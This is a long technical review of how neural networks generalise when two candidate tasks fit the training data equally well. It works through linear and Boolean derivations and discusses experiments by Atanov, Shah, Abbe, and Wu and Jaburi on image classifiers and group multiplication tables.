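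Networks tended to learn the task with the higher AS, and their answers followed that task when the two scores differed sufficiently. Small differences were enough, as the axis for the difference in AS in Atanov and colleagues' scatter plot is marked only from −0.10 to 0.10, while the accuracy axis is marked from 0.2 to 0.8. The researchers present this as an empirical clue and leave explaining it to future theory. The result fits the earlier finding by Scimeca and colleagues that networks choosing among equally predictive cues rely on colour, since several of the discovered tasks look like colour tasks.

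When the two scores were close, accuracy was near 0.5 against both tasks. As with the eight toys, that could mean every run was guessing. The researchers therefore measured AS again, this time on the adversarial split, and it stayed high in most of these cases. The marks for this score run from 0.75 to 0.90, so none of the plotted pairs can be near the 0.5 that guessing would produce. Runs trained on ambiguous labels agreed about as often as runs trained on an ordinary human-made task. Atanov and colleagues conclude that the networks reach "a consistent solution, which, however, differs from both" tasks.

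When accuracy against both candidates is 0.5, Proposition 1 implies that the majority labelling differs from each candidate on at least 25% of the test images if the AS is 0.75, and on at least 40% if the AS is 0.90. These differences are too large for the majority labelling to be either candidate task with a few errors.

Training only two networks for each AS does not undermine this result, because two runs that happened to adopt the same candidate would score close to 100% or 0%, not 50%. Two networks that agree on 80% of the images can't differ in accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, so if one scores 50%, the other must score between 30% and 70%. This rules out a split in which some runs learn one candidate and the rest learn the other.

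The runs on a typical split also probably do not divide between two opposite third functions, because about half of the two-network comparisons would then have shown very low agreement. But with so few runs for each split, an occasional run that learns something different could easily have gone unnoticed.

The experiment gives less evidence about whether the solutions had settled. Standard training lasted 100 passes through the data, and Atanov and colleagues do not report whether the answers on the disagreement set were still changing at that point.

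### Less interesting reasons for the agreement

The networks could also produce these scores by giving nearly every image the same label. If each run labeled a random 85% of the images "yes", agreement would be about 0.75, the bottom of the observed range. Atanov and colleagues do not report how often the networks gave each label on the disagreement sets.

The researchers were aware of the problem elsewhere in the study. Untrained networks usually give all the images one label, which the researchers dismiss as a trivial way to get a high AS. They therefore ranked the outputs and divided them in half. The penalty for similar tasks also keeps one-sided labellings out of the discovered set. Both precautions apply only to the tasks, not to the answers of networks trained on an ambiguous split.

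There are two reasons to doubt that one-sided answers explain the result. First, the training labels were roughly balanced, at least in the CIFAR-10 split that the researchers illustrate, where each of the four combinations of labels covers between 23% and 27% of the images. Second, the networks used both labels when one task had a clearly higher AS. A network that matches a balanced labelling on 80% of the images has to use each label at least 30% of the time. One-sided answers would therefore have to appear mainly when the scores are close, and nothing in the set-up gives a reason to expect that.

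The six pairs of human-made tasks are an exception, because each of those tasks gives one label to a whole class. Suppose one task labels aeroplanes, cars, ships, lorries and birds "yes", and the other labels the same four vehicles and cats "yes". The agreement set then contains four classes of vehicle labelled "yes" and four of animal labelled "no". The disagreement set contains only birds and cats, which are absent from the training data. The network will probably label both "no", so run after run would score 0.5 against each candidate, with an AS near 1. The third function in this example is "vehicle", a more sensible rule than either candidate. Such results would count as third functions under the definition, but they would reveal little about how a network handles two cues in the same picture. Only six of the 91 pairs are of this kind, so they can't be the whole explanation.

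Another possibility is that the runs agree because untrained copies of ResNet-18 are already similar. Runs trained on random labels agree at close to chance, which is some evidence against this, but they are an imperfect control. An adversarial split leaves about half the images for training, and smaller training sets raise AS on random labels, although AS stayed below the score for human-made tasks at every size the researchers tried. Memorising random labels may also move a network's weights further from their starting point than learning an orderly task does, in which case more of the initial similarity would survive on an adversarial split.

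The test images may contribute as well. Atanov and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on house numbers, satellite pictures, textures and pure noise. For ResNet-18 and the feed-forward network, AS on the discovered tasks was almost as high on these images as on CIFAR-10. The researchers suggest that the discovered tasks depend on cues present in any kind of image. That is plausible for satellite pictures, but images of random noise all have nearly the same average colour, so networks that respond to colour might give them all one label and agree simply because the images differ so little. This problem is less severe for the disagreement sets, which contain ordinary photographs.

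### One architecture and an unnamed labelling

The paired experiment appears to use only ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, since the researchers specify no other network for it. Their own comparisons suggest that the details would change with another architecture. Across the human-made tasks, AS for ResNet-18 and AS for the feed-forward network had a correlation of 0.8, but adding the tasks discovered with ResNet-18 reduced it to 0.17. Two tasks with equal scores for one architecture may therefore have very different scores for another. If the link between AS and learning holds generally, a vision transformer could learn one of the candidates on a pair where ResNet-18 learns a third solution, and it would learn third solutions on other pairs. Running the same 91 splits on a second architecture would test this and show whether the third labellings are the same for both.

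Atanov and colleagues do not identify the third labelling in any of the pairs. They show no images from its two classes and don't compare it with the other discovered tasks. Looking at the images might not help much, because a rule can be simple and reproducible but invisible to people, as in the green-pixel task. For that task, the researchers could confirm what the networks had learned by replacing pixels with noise, but they knew in advance which pixel to test.

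The experiment also leaves open whether the networks mixed the two candidate tasks or used some other cue. Accuracy can't be used to distinguish these explanations, because with only two labels, any third function matches one task or the other wherever the two disagree, and so looks like a mixture. If the networks did mix the tasks, the strength of the cues in an image should predict which task they follow. For example, if one task depends on blue backgrounds and the other on vehicles, a network that blends them should follow the colour task on vividly blue images and the vehicle task on images with a large, clear lorry against a dull background. The task networks that define the discovered tasks give a probability for each image, which could serve as a measure of cue strength. If those probabilities did not predict which task the networks followed, a cue outside both tasks would become the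 more likely explanation.

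## Why training can produce a third function

The image classifiers reached a third solution mainly when neither task had a clear advantage. A linear classifier with two inputs can behave the same way and is small enough to analyse by hand.

### Two cues of equal size

Suppose each input describes a toy with two numbers. x₁ measures how red the toy is, with negative values for blue, and x₂ measures how round it is, with negative values for angular. Candidate 1 answers yes when x₁ is positive, and candidate 2 answers yes when x₂ is positive. In the training set, both numbers always have the same sign as the label y, which is +1 for yes and −1 for no. Their magnitudes, a and b, vary from toy to toy, so x₁ = ya and x₂ = yb.

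A linear classifier computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and outputs yes if the score is positive. The weights (1, 0) give candidate 1 and (0, 1) give candidate 2, but every other pair of positive weights fits the training set too. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) starts from the established result that, when a straight boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent leads a linear network to the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example.

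We can find that classifier by scaling the weights so that w₁a + w₂b is at least 1 for every training example. The margin is then 1/√(w₁² + w₂²), so the maximum-margin classifier has the smallest weights that meet this condition.

Let a and b each range from 1 to 3, in every combination. Swapping the two cues leaves this training set unchanged, so swapping the two weights of a maximum-margin solution must give another maximum-margin solution. The maximum-margin solution is unique, so its weights are equal. The weakest example, with a = b = 1, requires w₁ + w₂ to be at least 1, which makes both weights 1/2. The margin is √2, or about 1.41, compared with 1 for a classifier that uses a single cue, so the blend is better than either candidate by the criterion that governs training.

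The blend follows the stronger cue when the cues conflict. For a toy that is very red and slightly angular, (3, −1), the score is 3/2 − 1/2 = 1, so the answer is yes, matching candidate 1. For (1, −3), the score is −1, so the answer is no, matching candidate 2. If each cue is the stronger one in half of the conflicts, accuracy against each candidate is 50%. Every run approaches the same weights, so the agreement score (AS) is 1, which, together with the 50% accuracies, is the result expected from a reproducible third function.

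The result holds only if training has a unique solution to approach and goes on long enough for the starting weights to stop mattering. The cues must also have the same scale. They must vary in strength, because the score is zero whenever two conflicting cues are equally strong.

### What happens when one cue is larger

Suppose every training input is (y, 2y), so the second cue is always twice the first. The score equals y only if w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, and the smallest weights that satisfy this are 1/5 and 2/5. The second cue has twice the weight and twice the size, so it contributes four times as much to the score. On the conflicting input (1, −2), the score is 1/5 − 4/5 = −3/5, which has the sign of the larger cue. The same is true of every conflicting input (y, −2y).

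Doubling the second cue in the earlier training set, where the strengths ranged from 1 to 3, produces the same weights. The first cue could then outweigh the second only if a were more than four times b, which never happens in that range.

| Conflicting input before doubling | Score, equal scale | Score, cue 2 doubled |
|---|---|---|
| (3, −1) | 1 (follows cue 1) | −1/5 (follows cue 2) |
| (1, −3) | −1 (follows cue 2) | −11/5 (follows cue 2) |
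| (−3, 1) | −1 (follows cue 1) | 1/5 (follows cue 2) |
| (−1, 3) | 1 (follows cue 2) | 11/5 (follows cue 2) |

A modest difference in scale has therefore turned a third function into one that fully matches candidate 2. Such a difference doesn't always have this effect, because the maximum margin depends only on the training examples nearest the boundary. Suppose the training set contained only the strength pairs (3, 1) and (1, 3). Doubling the second cue turns these into (3, 2) and (1, 6), and the maximum-margin weights become 3/13 and 2/13. The classifier then follows cue 1 on (3, −2) and cue 2 on (1, −6), so it still matches each candidate half the time.

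### A Boolean case that ends in a tie

Many reasoning tasks have inputs that are either on or off, with no strengths to compare. In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) study what models learn about such inputs when training leaves out part of the input space. They write each bit as +1 or −1. Any function of the bits can then be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of products of bits. The degree of a product is the number of bits in it.

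Their central definition is the *minimum-degree interpolator*, the function that fits the training set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients at the highest degree. Ties are broken by the sum at the next degree down, and so on. There is always exactly one such function, because if two different functions tied at every degree, their average would also fit the training set and would have a smaller sum at each degree where their coefficients differ.

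Let candidate 1 be x₁x₃, which is +1 when bits 1 and 3 match, and let candidate 2 be x₂x₃. If x₁ = x₂ throughout training, the candidates always agree. Every function of the three bits that fits the training set has the form

x₁x₃ + α(x₁ − x₂) + β(1 − x₁x₂) + γ(x₁x₃ − x₂x₃) + δ(x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)

because each bracket is zero when x₁ = x₂. The total at degree 3 is δ², so δ must be 0. The total at degree 2 is β² + (1 + γ)² + γ², which is smallest when β = 0 and γ = −1/2. The total at degree 1 is then 2α², so α = 0. What remains is

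(x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) / 2

This is the average of the two candidates. Its total at degree 2 is 1/2, compared with 1 for either candidate. On the disagreement set, x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs, so the two terms cancel and the output is zero.

An output of zero means neither yes nor no, so if a developer uses the sign of the output as the label, the label depends on the small error left over from training. If those errors vary at random between runs, AS will be about 0.5, even though all the runs have learned nearly the same numerical function. So averaging alone does not guarantee reproducible labels.

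A cue that is neither candidate can decide the label when the candidates conflict. Suppose the candidates are x₁ and x₂, and a third bit, x₃, which the developer has overlooked, also matches the label throughout training. The minimum-degree interpolator is then (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/3. When x₁ and x₂ conflict, they cancel and the output is x₃/3, so every run gives the label that x₃ indicates. If x₃ is positive in half of the conflicts of each kind, accuracy against each candidate is 50% and AS is 1. In images, the overlooked cue could be as slight as one colour channel.

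Abbe and colleagues prove that a random features model learns the minimum-degree interpolator in the limit of many features and many input bits. Such a model is a network with one hidden layer whose hidden weights stay fixed at random values while the output weights train. The proof requires a target that depends on few bits, a suitable activation function and output weights that start at zero. It therefore applies to the pair x₁x₃ and x₂x₃. Their proofs for linear networks cover only a linear target with one input bit frozen during training, so they don't apply to products of bits.

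The evidence for transformers is experimental. Abbe and colleagues trained encoder-only transformers on three target functions with 15-bit inputs and found solutions very close to the minimum-degree ones. Multilayer perceptrons showed the same preference less strongly. These results are averages over ten runs, and such averages would be ambiguous if two candidates were tied. If half of the runs learned x₁x₃ and half learned x₂x₃, the average coefficients would also be 1/2 and 1/2.

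### Averaging or sampling

That possibility suggests a different account of training, in which each run picks one of the fitting functions at random. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested how closely ordinary training resembles this random choice. They defined a function as a complete pattern of answers on a test set and trained between 10,000 and 1,000,000 networks per setting to count how often each pattern appeared. They compared these frequencies with a Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that a network with random weights would produce a pattern, given that the network fits the training set.

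The two probabilities were similar for several kinds of network and for tasks with handwritten digits, clothing and film reviews. Both strongly favoured simple patterns. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) had earlier found the same thing for Boolean functions. Simple patterns are favoured because far more settings of the weights produce simple functions than complicated ones.

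Averaging and sampling give different predictions when the candidates are equally simple. Under sampling, half of the runs adopt each candidate, so AS is 0.5 and there is no third function. If one candidate is simple enough that 80% of the runs adopt it, AS rises to 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Sampling can produce a reproducible third function only if that function is much more probable than either candidate, as "vehicle" might be when the candidates are "vehicle or bird" and "vehicle or cat". *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) describes the same idea in terms of the loss surface, where the probability that a posterior sample lands in a given minimum is proportional to the posterior mass around it. Many runs can therefore end in the same broad minimum.

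In a linear model, the size of the starting weights determines which of the two accounts is right. Suppose every training input is (y, y), where y is the target, and the model trains by gradient descent on squared error. Each update changes both weights by the same amount, so their sum approaches 1 but their difference never changes. If both weights start at zero, the model ends at (1/2, 1/2), the average of the candidates. If they start at random values with a standard deviation of 1, it ends at a random solution whose distribution is exactly the Bayesian posterior.

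On the conflicting input (3, −1), the averaged solution always follows the stronger cue. The randomly started runs follow it only about 64% of the time, which gives an AS of about 0.54. Making the starting weights ten times smaller raises AS on that input above 0.999. With the logistic loss, the weights keep growing during training, and their initial values have less and less influence.

Nonlinear networks have shown both patterns. Shah and colleagues trained feed-forward networks on data with 50 equally simple, equally predictive cues, and separate runs relied on different cues. That looks like sampling, although the networks had little data and reached only about 75% test accuracy. The image classifiers agreed with one another at near-ties, which fits averaging better. Sampling would also explain this agreement if the third labelling were simpler for the network than either task.

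### Why networks often commit to one cue

Shah and colleagues show that a network can ignore a cue completely, even when blending cues would give a larger margin. They measure a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces its boundary needs. A linear cue needs one, while a "slab" cue, whose classes alternate in bands, needs several. They prove that a ReLU network (one whose units output zero for negative inputs) with one hidden layer relies almost exclusively on the linear cue when it is paired with a three-band slab. With d inputs, the network's weight on the linear cue is roughly √d times its weight on the slab cue.

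Scrambling a cue across the test examples shows whether a trained network uses it. In experiments, scrambling the linear cue reduced trained networks to guessing, while scrambling all the slab cues at once had no effect. Both results held with 249 slab cues and a single linear one. Networks used the linear cue even when it was only 95% reliable and the slab cues were always right, so they reached only about 95% accuracy.

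In a more natural test, Shah and colleagues joined pairs of pictures so that a handwritten 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks, including ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet, relied only on the digit. GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy when given only the vehicle images, so the vehicle cue wasn't too hard to learn. But *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) examines the leading spectral components of networks trained on the same task and finds that they do pick up the vehicle images, so a network can apparently represent a cue that has no visible effect on its answers.

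*Gradient starvation* is one mechanism that produces such commitment. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. With the logistic loss, an example with a score of m in favour of its correct label contributes to each update in proportion to 1/(1 + eᵐ). This factor is 0.5 at m = 0 and about 0.007 once a fast-learned cue has raised m to 5, so the slower cue then receives roughly 75 times less signal from that example.

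*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves this for two coupled features. Strengthening the stronger feature reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. When all features are equally strong, the response to each depends on how well that feature correlates with the labels. Two perfectly predictive features of equal strength would therefore both keep their influence, which agrees with the blend in the linear example.

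A related property, *availability*, is how easily a network can extract a cue, regardless of how well the cue predicts the labels. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, varied availability and predictiveness separately. When two cues were each right 90% of the time, nonlinear networks relied more on the larger one, and deeper networks did so more strongly. In images of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label, ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when it was the less reliable cue. For Boolean inputs, *Sometimes less is more* (2026) controls availability through a cue's degree, the number of bits that a network must multiply to read it.

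In tests by Hermann and colleagues, linear models showed little preference for the larger cue. This differs from the (y, 2y) example because the cues in those tests were noisy. When each cue is sometimes wrong, the training data determine the best weighting, and doubling a cue halves its weight without changing any answers. In the (y, 2y) example, the cues never disagree, so many weightings fit the data equally well. The preference for small weights then determines which one the model learns, and that depends on the scale of the cues.

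Hermann and colleagues also prove that linear networks are unbiased, but in a narrower sense. Their measure tracks how the shape of the learned function changes as one cue grows or shrinks. In the low-noise limit they analyse, a linear network can learn only one function, and rescaling a cue changes that function's size but not its shape, so the measured bias is zero. Yet for equally predictive cues with sizes 1 and 2, the function is x₁/5 + 2x₂/5, the same weighting as in the (y, 2y) example. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out commitment when the cues always agree.

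For ReLU networks, when the cues themselves are positive predictors, the same measure gives a preference with the sign of a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂², where a is a cue's size and μ increases with its reliability. A blend is most plausible when the two products are equal and the preference disappears, though the theorem doesn't establish what a trained network does in that case.

### Patchwork solutions

A network can also combine two strategies by using each on different inputs. *Learning Explanations That Are Hard to Vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz et al., 2020) calls this a *patchwork* solution and gives the example of two second-hand books of chess puzzles. One has the moves marked with red arrows, and the other has the solutions written out by hand. A student can solve every puzzle in both books by following the arrows in one and the handwriting in the other, without learning any chess.

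Parascandolo and colleagues trace such solutions to the way training combines examples. Suppose one group of examples produces the gradient (1, 0) and another produces (0, 1). The average, (1/2, 1/2), changes both weights, so the network learns both shortcuts even though each helps with only one group. They compare averaging to a logical "or". A geometric mean would be zero in both positions, so the network would learn neither shortcut.

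Something similar could happen when both candidates fit every example but the clearer cue varies from one example to the next. In some photographs the colour might be vivid and the object blurred, and in others the reverse. A network could then learn to use colour for the first kind and shape for the second. On the disagreement set it would follow whichever cue was clearer, so its scores could look just like those of a linear blend. But a blend adds up the evidence from both cues, while this patchwork uses only one of them on any given input.

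Parascandolo and colleagues also point out that learning stops once the loss is low enough. The network can then keep any shortcut it has picked up, including a crude early heuristic that it would have dropped if it had kept learning from the data. They hypothesise that patchwork solutions generalise poorly, and support this with experiments on data from several distinct sources.

### Recent theory and what it covers

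Theory from 2025 and 2026 gives reasons to expect both blending and commitment. In *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), a study of ReLU networks, a pathway that uses all the input features learns at least as fast as one that uses only some of them. This favours blending, because two cues that always agree in training reinforce each other in a shared pathway. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes two-layer networks with small starting weights as learning one feature at a time, with a plateau in the loss before each drop. This favours commitment, because if the first feature is enough to fit an ambiguous training set, little signal remains for learning the second. Small starting weights could then lead a network to commit to one cue, whereas in the linear model they led every run to the same blend.

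The outcome can also depend on the network's initial weights. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) trains small networks to reproduce two features at once. One type of starting configuration led to two kinds of solution. Either each feature got its own designated neuron, or both designated neurons stayed near the first feature and other neurons shared the second. The kind of solution depended on the scale of the weights and their initial direction, both of which can vary with the seed.

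*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) analyses linear networks on clustered data in which most examples contain a shortcut. It gives a cluster's final influence as πm/(σ² + πm²), where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero, and σ² is the average variance within clusters. With m = 1 and σ² = 1, a cluster with 90% of the data has an influence of 0.47, and one with 10% has 0.09. With σ² = 0.01, the values are 0.99 and 0.91. Frequency therefore matters much more when the examples within a cluster vary more. Lim and colleagues also find that the imbalance between clusters can persist even when training limits the margin, so a preference for large margins is not its only cause.

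*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the rule that takes the fewest bits to describe together with its errors. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and its errors add 0.2 bits per example, while an accurate rule takes 1,100 bits and makes no errors. The shortcut has the shorter total until there are 5,000 examples. In an ambiguous training set, however, neither candidate makes errors, so more data of the same kind never changes which is shorter. By this account, a third function would appear only if its description were shorter than those of both candidates.

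Most of the proofs stop well short of the deep networks in which researchers observe these effects:

| Effect | What the proofs cover | What the experiments cover |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-degree solutions (Abbe and colleagues) | Random features models; some linear networks | Transformers; multilayer perceptrons, less strongly |
| Simplicity bias (Shah and colleagues) | ReLU networks with one hidden layer | Deep convolutional networks; recurrent networks |
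| Starvation (*Gradient Starvation*) | Very wide networks, treated as linear in their weights | Two-layer ReLU and convolutional networks |
| Availability (Hermann and colleagues) | Very wide two-layer networks, with an approximation for ReLU | Deeper feed-forward networks; ResNet-18 |
| Influence of frequent clusters (Lim and colleagues) | Linear networks | Two-layer ReLU networks; ResNet-18 |
| Sampling of simple functions (Mingard and colleagues) | None; the evidence is a numerical comparison | Feed-forward, convolutional and recurrent networks |

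*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) defines simplicity bias more generally, but it also covers only networks with one hidden layer. None of these proofs establishes that a deep nonlinear network will blend two tied candidates. The linear and Boolean derivations show how a third function could arise in such a network, but finding out whether it does requires retraining.

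Retraining with new seeds doesn't show whether the result depends on the optimiser. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) compares several optimisers on tasks where different patterns compete. The optimisers failed in the same way on a task with many irrelevant inputs, but behaved differently on a task with a rare type of example. So a third function that appears in every run with one optimiser might not appear with another.

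## Networks trained on the overlap of two multiplication tables

Testing whether networks blend two tied candidates requires many training runs, and small networks that learn multiplication tables take so little compute that they can be retrained thousands of times. The tables come from *finite groups*. A finite group is a finite set with a rule that combines any two elements into an element of the same set. The rule must be associative, meaning that (ab)c = a(bc). One element must leave all the others unchanged when combined with them, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. For example, the hours on a clock face form a group under addition. The multiplication table of a group with n elements has n² entries, and each element appears exactly once in every row and column.

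Networks often learn these tables by *grokking*, meaning they memorise the training examples early and generalise to new ones much later. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) trained twenty networks on a random 40% of the table for S₅, the group of 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Every network had memorised its training products by step 390. All twenty eventually reached 95% accuracy on the rest of the table, but the median network took 64,050 steps. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) had already found consistent grokking on S₅ across 50 seeds.

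Wu and Jaburi (2025) trained networks on the products that two groups have in common, so either group's table would complete the training set. A random sample of one table, by contrast, usually has only one natural completion.

### Two groups with six elements

Write each of six elements as a pair (h, k), where h is 0, 1 or 2 and k is 0 or 1. The group Z₃ × Z₂ adds the two numbers separately, h on a three-hour clock and k on a two-hour clock:

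(h₁, k₁)(h₂, k₂) = (h₁ + h₂, k₁ + k₂)

The group S₃, the six ways to rearrange three objects, follows the same rule when k₁ = 0 but subtracts h₂ when k₁ = 1:

(h₁, 1)(h₂, k₂) = (h₁ − h₂, 1 + k₂)

Vojtěchovský and Wanless (2015), in *Closest multiplication tables of groups*, give this construction for any commutative group of odd size in place of Z₃.

The tables agree on all 18 products with k₁ = 0. When k₁ = 1 they agree only if h₂ = 0, which adds another 6. The agreement set therefore has 24 of the 36 products, and the other 12 are ambiguous. Here are the four ambiguous products that begin with (1, 1):

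| Product | Z₃ × Z₂ | S₃ | A hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1)(1, 0) | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| (1, 1)(2, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1)(1, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 1)(2, 1) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

Each product has six possible answers, so a network can also give any of the four elements that appear in neither group's table at that position. About 2.2 billion (6¹²) patterns of answers fit the training set.

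Most of these patterns are irregular, but two third functions are nearly as orderly as the groups. Suppose a network has learned that each element appears once in every row and column. In a column where h₂ is 1 or 2, the three training products use up the elements whose second number is k₂, so the missing entries must be the three elements with the other second number. The entry in row (h₁, 1) can't have h₁ as its first number, because the row already contains that element in a column where h₂ = 0. That leaves h₁ + h₂ or h₁ − h₂ as the first number. The choice must be the same for h₂ = 1 and h₂ = 2, but it can differ between k₂ = 0 and k₂ = 1.

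That makes four completed tables. Adding in both cases gives Z₃ × Z₂, and subtracting in both gives S₃. The other two are hybrids that add in one case and subtract in the other, so each hybrid matches Z₃ × Z₂ on 6 of the 12 ambiguous products and S₃ on the other 6.

The hybrids are not associative, so they are not groups. With the hybrid in the table, ((0, 1)(1, 0))(0, 1) = (1, 0), but (0, 1)((1, 0)(0, 1)) = (2, 0). Nothing in the training set penalises a network for learning a non-associative operation.

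### Larger groups

Wu and Jaburi build most of their pairs the same way. They replace Z₃ with a larger group H, and the change of sign with an automorphism of H, which is a rearrangement of its elements that preserves products. One group in the pair does not use the automorphism, while the other applies it to h₂ whenever k₁ = 1. The fraction of the table that overlaps is then one half plus half the fraction of H that the automorphism leaves unchanged.

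For S₅ and A₅ × Z₂, H is A₅, the 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps. The reshuffling leaves 6 of them in place, so the overlap is 55%, or 7,920 of 14,400 products. Ivanyos, Le Gall and Yoshida (2011) proved in *On the distance between non-isomorphic groups* that two groups of the same size with different structures share at most 7/9 of their products, however their elements are matched, so at least 22% of the table is always ambiguous.

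| Pair of groups | Overlap | Full tables that networks learned |
|---|---|---|
| S₅ and A₅ × Z₂ | 55% | S₅ in about 4% of runs, A₅ × Z₂ in about 6%, neither in about 90% |
| S₄ and A₄ × Z₂ | 58% | S₄ in 6.5% of runs, A₄ × Z₂ in 0.5%, neither in 93% |
| Z₄₈ × Z₂ and a non-commutative variant | 75% | only Z₄₈ × Z₂ |
| Z₁₀₀ and Z₅₀ × Z₂ | 51% | neither |

The S₅ experiment had 100 runs, which differed only in their initial weights. A difference between 4 runs and 6 could easily be due to chance, and Wu and Jaburi claim no preference there. The S₄ experiment had 10,000 runs, and the networks settled on S₄ 13 times as often as on its rival.

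They suspect that networks prefer Z₄₈ × Z₂ because commutative groups are simpler, but warn that this may be a coincidence. One score they tried, which is higher for groups that need larger matrices to represent them, did not predict the preferences in the few experiments they ran.

Networks normally learn S₅ from a random 40% of its table, but here they failed 90% of the time. Ambiguity could explain this, but so could the overlap's very uneven coverage of the table. The overlap includes every product whose first element has k₁ = 0 and only 10% of those whose first element has k₁ = 1. Coverage matters a great deal in grokking. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), which reports success rates over at least ten seeds per setting, found that a chain of specialised networks could learn a composite task when a single network with the same amount of data could not, because the data densely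 covered each specialist's small task.

A control experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. The training set would keep all the S₅ products with k₁ = 0 and add a random 10% of the rest, chosen without regard to A₅ × Z₂. Coverage would be the same, but A₅ × Z₂ would no longer fit the data. If networks still failed 90% of the time, ambiguity would not be the main cause.

The Z₁₀₀ pair is also unusual because some answers appear more often than others in the overlap. Both groups are commutative, so the reshuffling construction can't produce this pair. Wu and Jaburi suggest that the uneven answer frequencies may prevent grokking. This is at least consistent with their other pairs, because the reshuffling construction always makes every answer equally common in the training set.

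This failure doesn't conflict with a theorem by Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*. They study the smallest-weight networks that fit part of a table with a fixed margin. They prove that for commutative groups, even the worst of these networks gets nearly all of the remaining products right as the groups grow. But they assume that the training products are a random sample. If the theorem applied to an overlap, the same networks would have to complete two different tables, which is impossible.

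The runs that learned neither table still generalised within the overlap. When Wu and Jaburi trained networks on a random 60% of the S₅ overlap, every network learned to answer the entire overlap correctly, including more than 3,000 products it had never seen, which memorisation alone can't explain. The networks had learned the part of the rule that both groups share, but most did not extend it to either full table.

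### Measuring how simple a solution is

If networks prefer simple solutions, the group they learn more often should be simpler for them. Wu and Jaburi tested this on the 10,000 networks, each with about 4,000 weights, trained on the S₄ overlap. Their main measure was the *local learning coefficient* (LLC). *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines it using V(ε), the volume of weight settings near a trained network's weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, and λ is the LLC.

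For a network with two weights and the loss w₁² + w₂², the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc with area πε, so the LLC, λ, is 1. For the loss w₁²w₂⁴, λ is only 1/4, because the loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so many more settings are within ε of the minimum. A low LLC means that many nearby settings work almost equally well, so describing the solution takes less precision. Each halving of ε adds about λ bits to the description.

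Researchers can't measure V(ε) directly in a real network. Lau and colleagues therefore sample weight settings near the trained one, favouring those with low loss, and estimate

λ ≈ (n / log n) × (average loss of the samples − loss of the trained network)

where n is the number of training examples.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* that, in Bayesian theory, a region of weights with training loss L and LLC λ has a negative log probability of about nL + λ log n, where n is the number of training examples. Suppose two regions fit the 336 products of the S₄ overlap equally well, but one has an LLC lower by 2. If the approximation holds at this sample size and the smaller terms cancel, that region is 336², or about 113,000, times as probable. Cullen and colleagues use the formula only to rank solutions.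 It doesn't determine whether or when gradient descent will move from one to another.

Wu and Jaburi also recorded the *weight norm* (the overall size of the weights) and the final training loss, which can keep falling after a network answers every training example correctly, as it becomes more confident in those answers. Networks that learned S₄ tended to have the lowest LLC, weight norm and training loss. Those that learned A₄ × Z₂ tended to have a higher LLC and training loss, but still lower than was typical of networks that learned neither. This fits a preference for simplicity, but the LLC and the training loss were so strongly correlated across runs that the experiment can't show which of them matters.

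Many networks that learned neither table also had a low LLC and a low training loss. Wu and Jaburi suspect that some of these learned simple solutions that belong to neither group, and perhaps to no group.

Wu and Jaburi found a second sign of this by counting how often a network's answers changed from one epoch to the next between epochs 2,500 and 3,000. Networks that had learned either table never changed an answer, while those that had learned neither often kept changing theirs, though many had stopped completely. The learning rate was constant throughout, and they expect that a decreasing one would have made the difference less obvious.

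A low LLC is weaker evidence of a simple rule here than it would be on ordinary data. Lau and colleagues note that the coefficient depends on the distribution of the data. If the loss covers only the overlap, weight changes that affect only the ambiguous products don't change the loss, and the freedom to make such changes lowers the LLC. A network could therefore have a low LLC partly because its answers for the ambiguous products are poorly constrained, which is nearly the opposite of having a simple rule for them.

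### Do the unsuccessful runs share a solution?

The networks that stopped changing had settled on third functions, at least over those 500 epochs, but the evidence so far does not show that these functions are reproducible. Wu and Jaburi describe the functions computed by the unsuccessful networks as diverse and, in general, not simply combinations of the two groups. It is therefore very unlikely that most of the 9,300 unsuccessful S₄ runs learned the same third function. The description also suggests that hybrids like those in the six-element example are not the usual outcome. Some smaller set of runs might still share a solution, but Wu and Jaburi report no agreement between runs.

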